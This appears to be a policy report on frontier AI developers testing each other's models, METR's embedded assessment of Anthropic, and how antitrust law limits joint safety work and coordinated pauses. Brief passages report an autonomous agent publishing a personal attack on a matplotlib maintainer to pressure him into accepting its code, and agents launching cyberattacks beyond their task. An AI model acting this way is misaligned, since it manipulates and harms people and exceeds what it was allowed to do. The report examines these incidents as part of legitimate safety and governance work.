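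They cited a real incident as a warning sign. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into accepting the change.

The 2026 work covered three times as many developers as the 2025 exercise, including xAI and two Chinese companies, none of which belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic presented it as a snapshot of its own research. Research by one company is easier to extend to more developers, because a researcher can test a public model without first negotiating with its developer. But it lacks the main attraction of an exchange, which is that each company agrees to be tested in return for testing the other.

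### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer could instead invite a third-party evaluator, which may be easier to trust with secrets because it does not sell a competing model. METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025. It received unredacted internal documents, including the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. OpenAI had tested the same model only through the public API.

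METR went much further in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

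METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A rival testing a released model could not have found this out because the evidence was inside the company.

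METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

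METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's power to redact did not prevent this criticism, although outsiders could not check all of the reasoning behind it.

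A third-party evaluator can see more than a rival can, but rivals learn less from its work. They can read METR's headline estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but they must rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot read. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, such information about capability is dangerous because it could encourage others to hurry. An assessment of how carefully Anthropic tests its models would have given rivals more information about its caution and less about its speed.

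### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could deal with some of these problems. Common rules for pre-release testing would make results from different companies easier to compare, and testing could happen early enough to affect a launch. The body would also decide which outside auditors qualify, under the current proposal, and could bring in evaluators such as METR so that rivals would not have to test each other's models.

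The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing the body privately when Amodei publicly called for AI developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, amid rising fears about the dangers of AI, The Straits Times reported.

In late September the body was still a plan, which the companies hoped to launch around the turn of the year. 李 questioned whether the rest of the industry would recognise it and how it would divide responsibilities with government regulators. Industry recognition matters because a developer that stays outside could skip the tests and release its models sooner. This would be less of a problem if governments or large customers required certification, but the companies are planning the body without government oversight.

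The new authority is modeled on FINRA, which is in a much stronger position. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises its work. If the new authority copied only FINRA's self-regulation, the companies under test would control the body that approves their auditors.

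## How competition law limits safety collaboration

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have competitors agree on rules for each other's products, and agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under American antitrust law. The law allows competitors to do research together but forbids them to agree to compete less, and some of the most ambitious safety proposals come close to such an agreement.

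### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a company that slows development on its own does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are normally per se illegal, meaning a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

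An agreement to pause AI development looks like an output restriction, which is normally illegal per se, but there are exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football, the Supreme Court recognised that teams must agree on things like the size of the field to have a game to sell. Courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with. AI developers could more easily use this second exception, because the first covers agreements that a product needs in order to exist, and developers can build models without agreeing to pause.

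Even under the rule of reason, safety can be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by saying that competition was dangerous.

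Developers who agreed to slow down because racing to build AI is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They have a better defence for joint testing, which can improve their products and help customers compare them. Felstead thinks a court might also be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause than it was to the engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had accepted that argument.

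Losing an antitrust case would be expensive. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. For example, if a court found that an agreement had reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for a million customers over a year, the customers would have lost $12 million and the companies would owe $36 million.

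### Ranking collaboration by legal risk

The ranking below is an inference from these general rules, since the details of an agreement can change the result.

| Form | Legal risk | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published joint paper | Very low | Private discussion of product plans while writing it |
| Tests of released models | Low | Exchanging unpublished findings about each other's products |
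| Tests of unreleased models | Moderate | Learning what a rival will launch and roughly when |
| Coordinated release | High | Agreeing when to release a model, or to whom |
| Agreed pause | Highest | Agreeing to stop development altogether |

The legal risk under competition law increases most when companies move from testing each other's unreleased models to coordinating their release. Testing gives a company information it could misuse, for example by timing its own launch to suit a rival's, while coordinating releases is itself an agreement to restrict what the companies sell.

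There can still be good safety reasons for coordinating a release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* discusses models with advanced hacking abilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI have at first released only to trusted partners. This gives defenders time to prepare and makes it harder for other developers to copy the models. But if several companies have similar models, one company's wide release can undo these benefits. They would all have to limit access, and a court might consider that an output restriction. The same problem arises if companies want to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary pre-release review in a recent executive order, but each fears falling behind its competitors by doing so alone.

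The risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead assesses four versions from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on a type of model after one of them fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Voluntary pauses: each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. With no agreement, there is little antitrust risk.
- A shared auditor: each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
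- A pausing agreement: the companies sign a contract with each other. A court could well find this per se illegal.
- A legal requirement: the government orders the pause. Companies that obey the law are not conspiring, so there is no violation.

To trust a pause, companies would want firm commitments, notice of failed tests, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help prove that an agreement existed. Antitrust law therefore makes it risky for a company to give a binding promise, even though the promise would be strong evidence to rivals that the company will be cautious.

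European Union law gives developers more room to defend an agreement that restricts competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans such agreements but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only necessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) examines cooperation between AI developers under these rules. Companies could in principle use the exemption to defend even a pause, whereas an American court applying the per se rule would not hear the defence. If every leading developer joined, however, they would struggle to show that substantial competition remained.

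### Does antitrust law deter safety work?

Developers used to have official guidance on working with competitors. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines that included "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

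According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they do not collaborate more. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model may need to warn the rival quickly, but a legal review takes time, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask for one. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, company lawyers would be unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees.

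The most specific evidence is about distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Chinese developers have used deceptive methods to distil American models, and the copies do not reliably keep the originals' safeguards. American companies could catch this sooner by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use. But Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it.

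Most of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Meserole's organisation represents the developers. The *Just Security* article was written by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject and supports it. Felstead also favours reform. They may be right, but a company that does not want to help its rivals can easily give legal advice as its reason, and *Just Security* acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. Distillation is also an unusual case, since stopping it would protect the companies' sales as well as public safety.

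Legal uncertainty does not seem to have stopped the lighter forms of collaboration. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Both efforts might have gone further if the law had been clearer.

### Existing legal tools

Developers already have several ways to reduce their legal risk, and all of them have gaps.

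| Tool | What it offers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, with possible limits on damages | Excludes output restrictions and suits formal projects better than quick exchanges |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences | Does not clearly cover other AI dangers, such as biological weapons |
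| Business review letters | The Justice Department's view of a specific plan | Often take months |
| New agency guidelines | General advice on what is allowed | Not yet issued, and would not stop private or state lawsuits |

The research act suits a planned series of mutual evaluations. It covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $12 million instead of $36 million in the subscription example. The act applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards, which might help the planned authority. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit.

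A 2015 cybersecurity law is a precedent for a new antitrust exemption for AI safety collaboration. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Some uncertainty remained, and Congress wrote this view into law in December 2015. According to Just Security, the law may have changed little about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain about what they could share.

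In 2026, the two agencies asked for public comment on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others urged them to address AI safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already had more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggested, according to a summary of the piece. That is probably true of research and testing, but none of the existing tools would reliably protect an agreement between developers to pause.

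### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would cover six kinds of risk, which Just Security summarises:

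- theft or weaponisation of AI, including through distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks;
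- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or that one of the four countries directs.

Under the bill, companies could share information and help each other with these risks, and could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model. The protection for delays is the bill's most controversial part, and calling the bill an information-sharing measure leaves it out. Latta had proposed similar wording in June, including this protection, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

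To use the protection, a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned from a rival. Before a coordinated delay, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to block conduct that violated antitrust law. A court could also stop companies that had acted in good faith if their conduct was likely to make the risk worse.

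The bill's condition that safety be the only purpose could be hard to meet. A delay might give a company time both to fix a dangerous model and to catch up with a rival, and the company's internal emails might mention both. Strict enforcement would limit abuse but leave careful companies unsure whether they could rely on the protection. They would also still face some litigation costs, because they would have to prove their case after someone sued.

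Industry groups support the bill, including the Software & Information Industry Association, which praised its balance between collaboration and antitrust protections (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). AIP's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists only the bill's introduction in the Senate. Supporters have also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow one at one stage. No exemption was in force by mid-September, when the argument became much more public.

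### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to make AI more capable at a slower pace. His main reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and third-party evaluators to check that they had. He did not propose a complete halt to training.

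The plan had three steps. First, companies would admit evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Governments would later seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei said some forms of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

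OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. Altman and Amodei could both be right, because current law probably allows companies to exchange safety tests and work on common standards, but agreeing to limit how quickly they improve their products is much riskier.

Critics suspected the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. In October, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then, companies had approached Congress and regulators about what *Law360* described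 as a broad exemption, which went well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported critics' fears that the proposals would entrench the largest companies, and cited Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere. Smaller developers have their own reason to worry that an exemption from competition law could shelter a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell. The leading companies could slow down together without losing customers to each other, then use safety standards to keep smaller companies out. Independent evaluators could check whether companies were using a delay for safety work, but could not easily tell whether the companies would have delayed anyway for profit.

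Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for private safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their proposal would leave the main decisions to government.

Most of the antitrust experts on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, including faster replies to requests for business review letters. The Chamber published their anonymous answers in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert warned that industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* case might prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition, and preferred guidance because agencies could change it more easily than Congress could change a law. One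 was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers do not show how common these views are among antitrust lawyers.

Guidance would help most with research and testing, where the law is probably already favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. It would help less with a pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would avoid much of this problem. It proposed required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development. If the law required a slowdown, companies would not need to agree on one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which a company can do alone without violating Section 1.

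### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the United States and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

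The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' favourable replies as acceptance. They say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" the agreement. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

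The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing to do what it proposes. Companies can hold the same opinion, and even act alike, without making a deal. The plaintiffs will need to show that the executives committed their companies to a slowdown. The executives' public support for the idea makes that easier to allege, but the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

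The lawsuit challenges private companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. It does not challenge joint papers or mutual evaluations. The plaintiffs also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, or object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Even so, the case could make lawyers more cautious about other collaboration. The plaintiffs also cite a statement that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, made on the day the company disclosed its work on common standards. He said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If ordinary safety meetings can serve as evidence of a slowdown agreement, companies have a reason to keep records of what they discuss and to avoid discussing release dates. News coverage has so far reported only the filing, not a ruling on whether the case can proceed.
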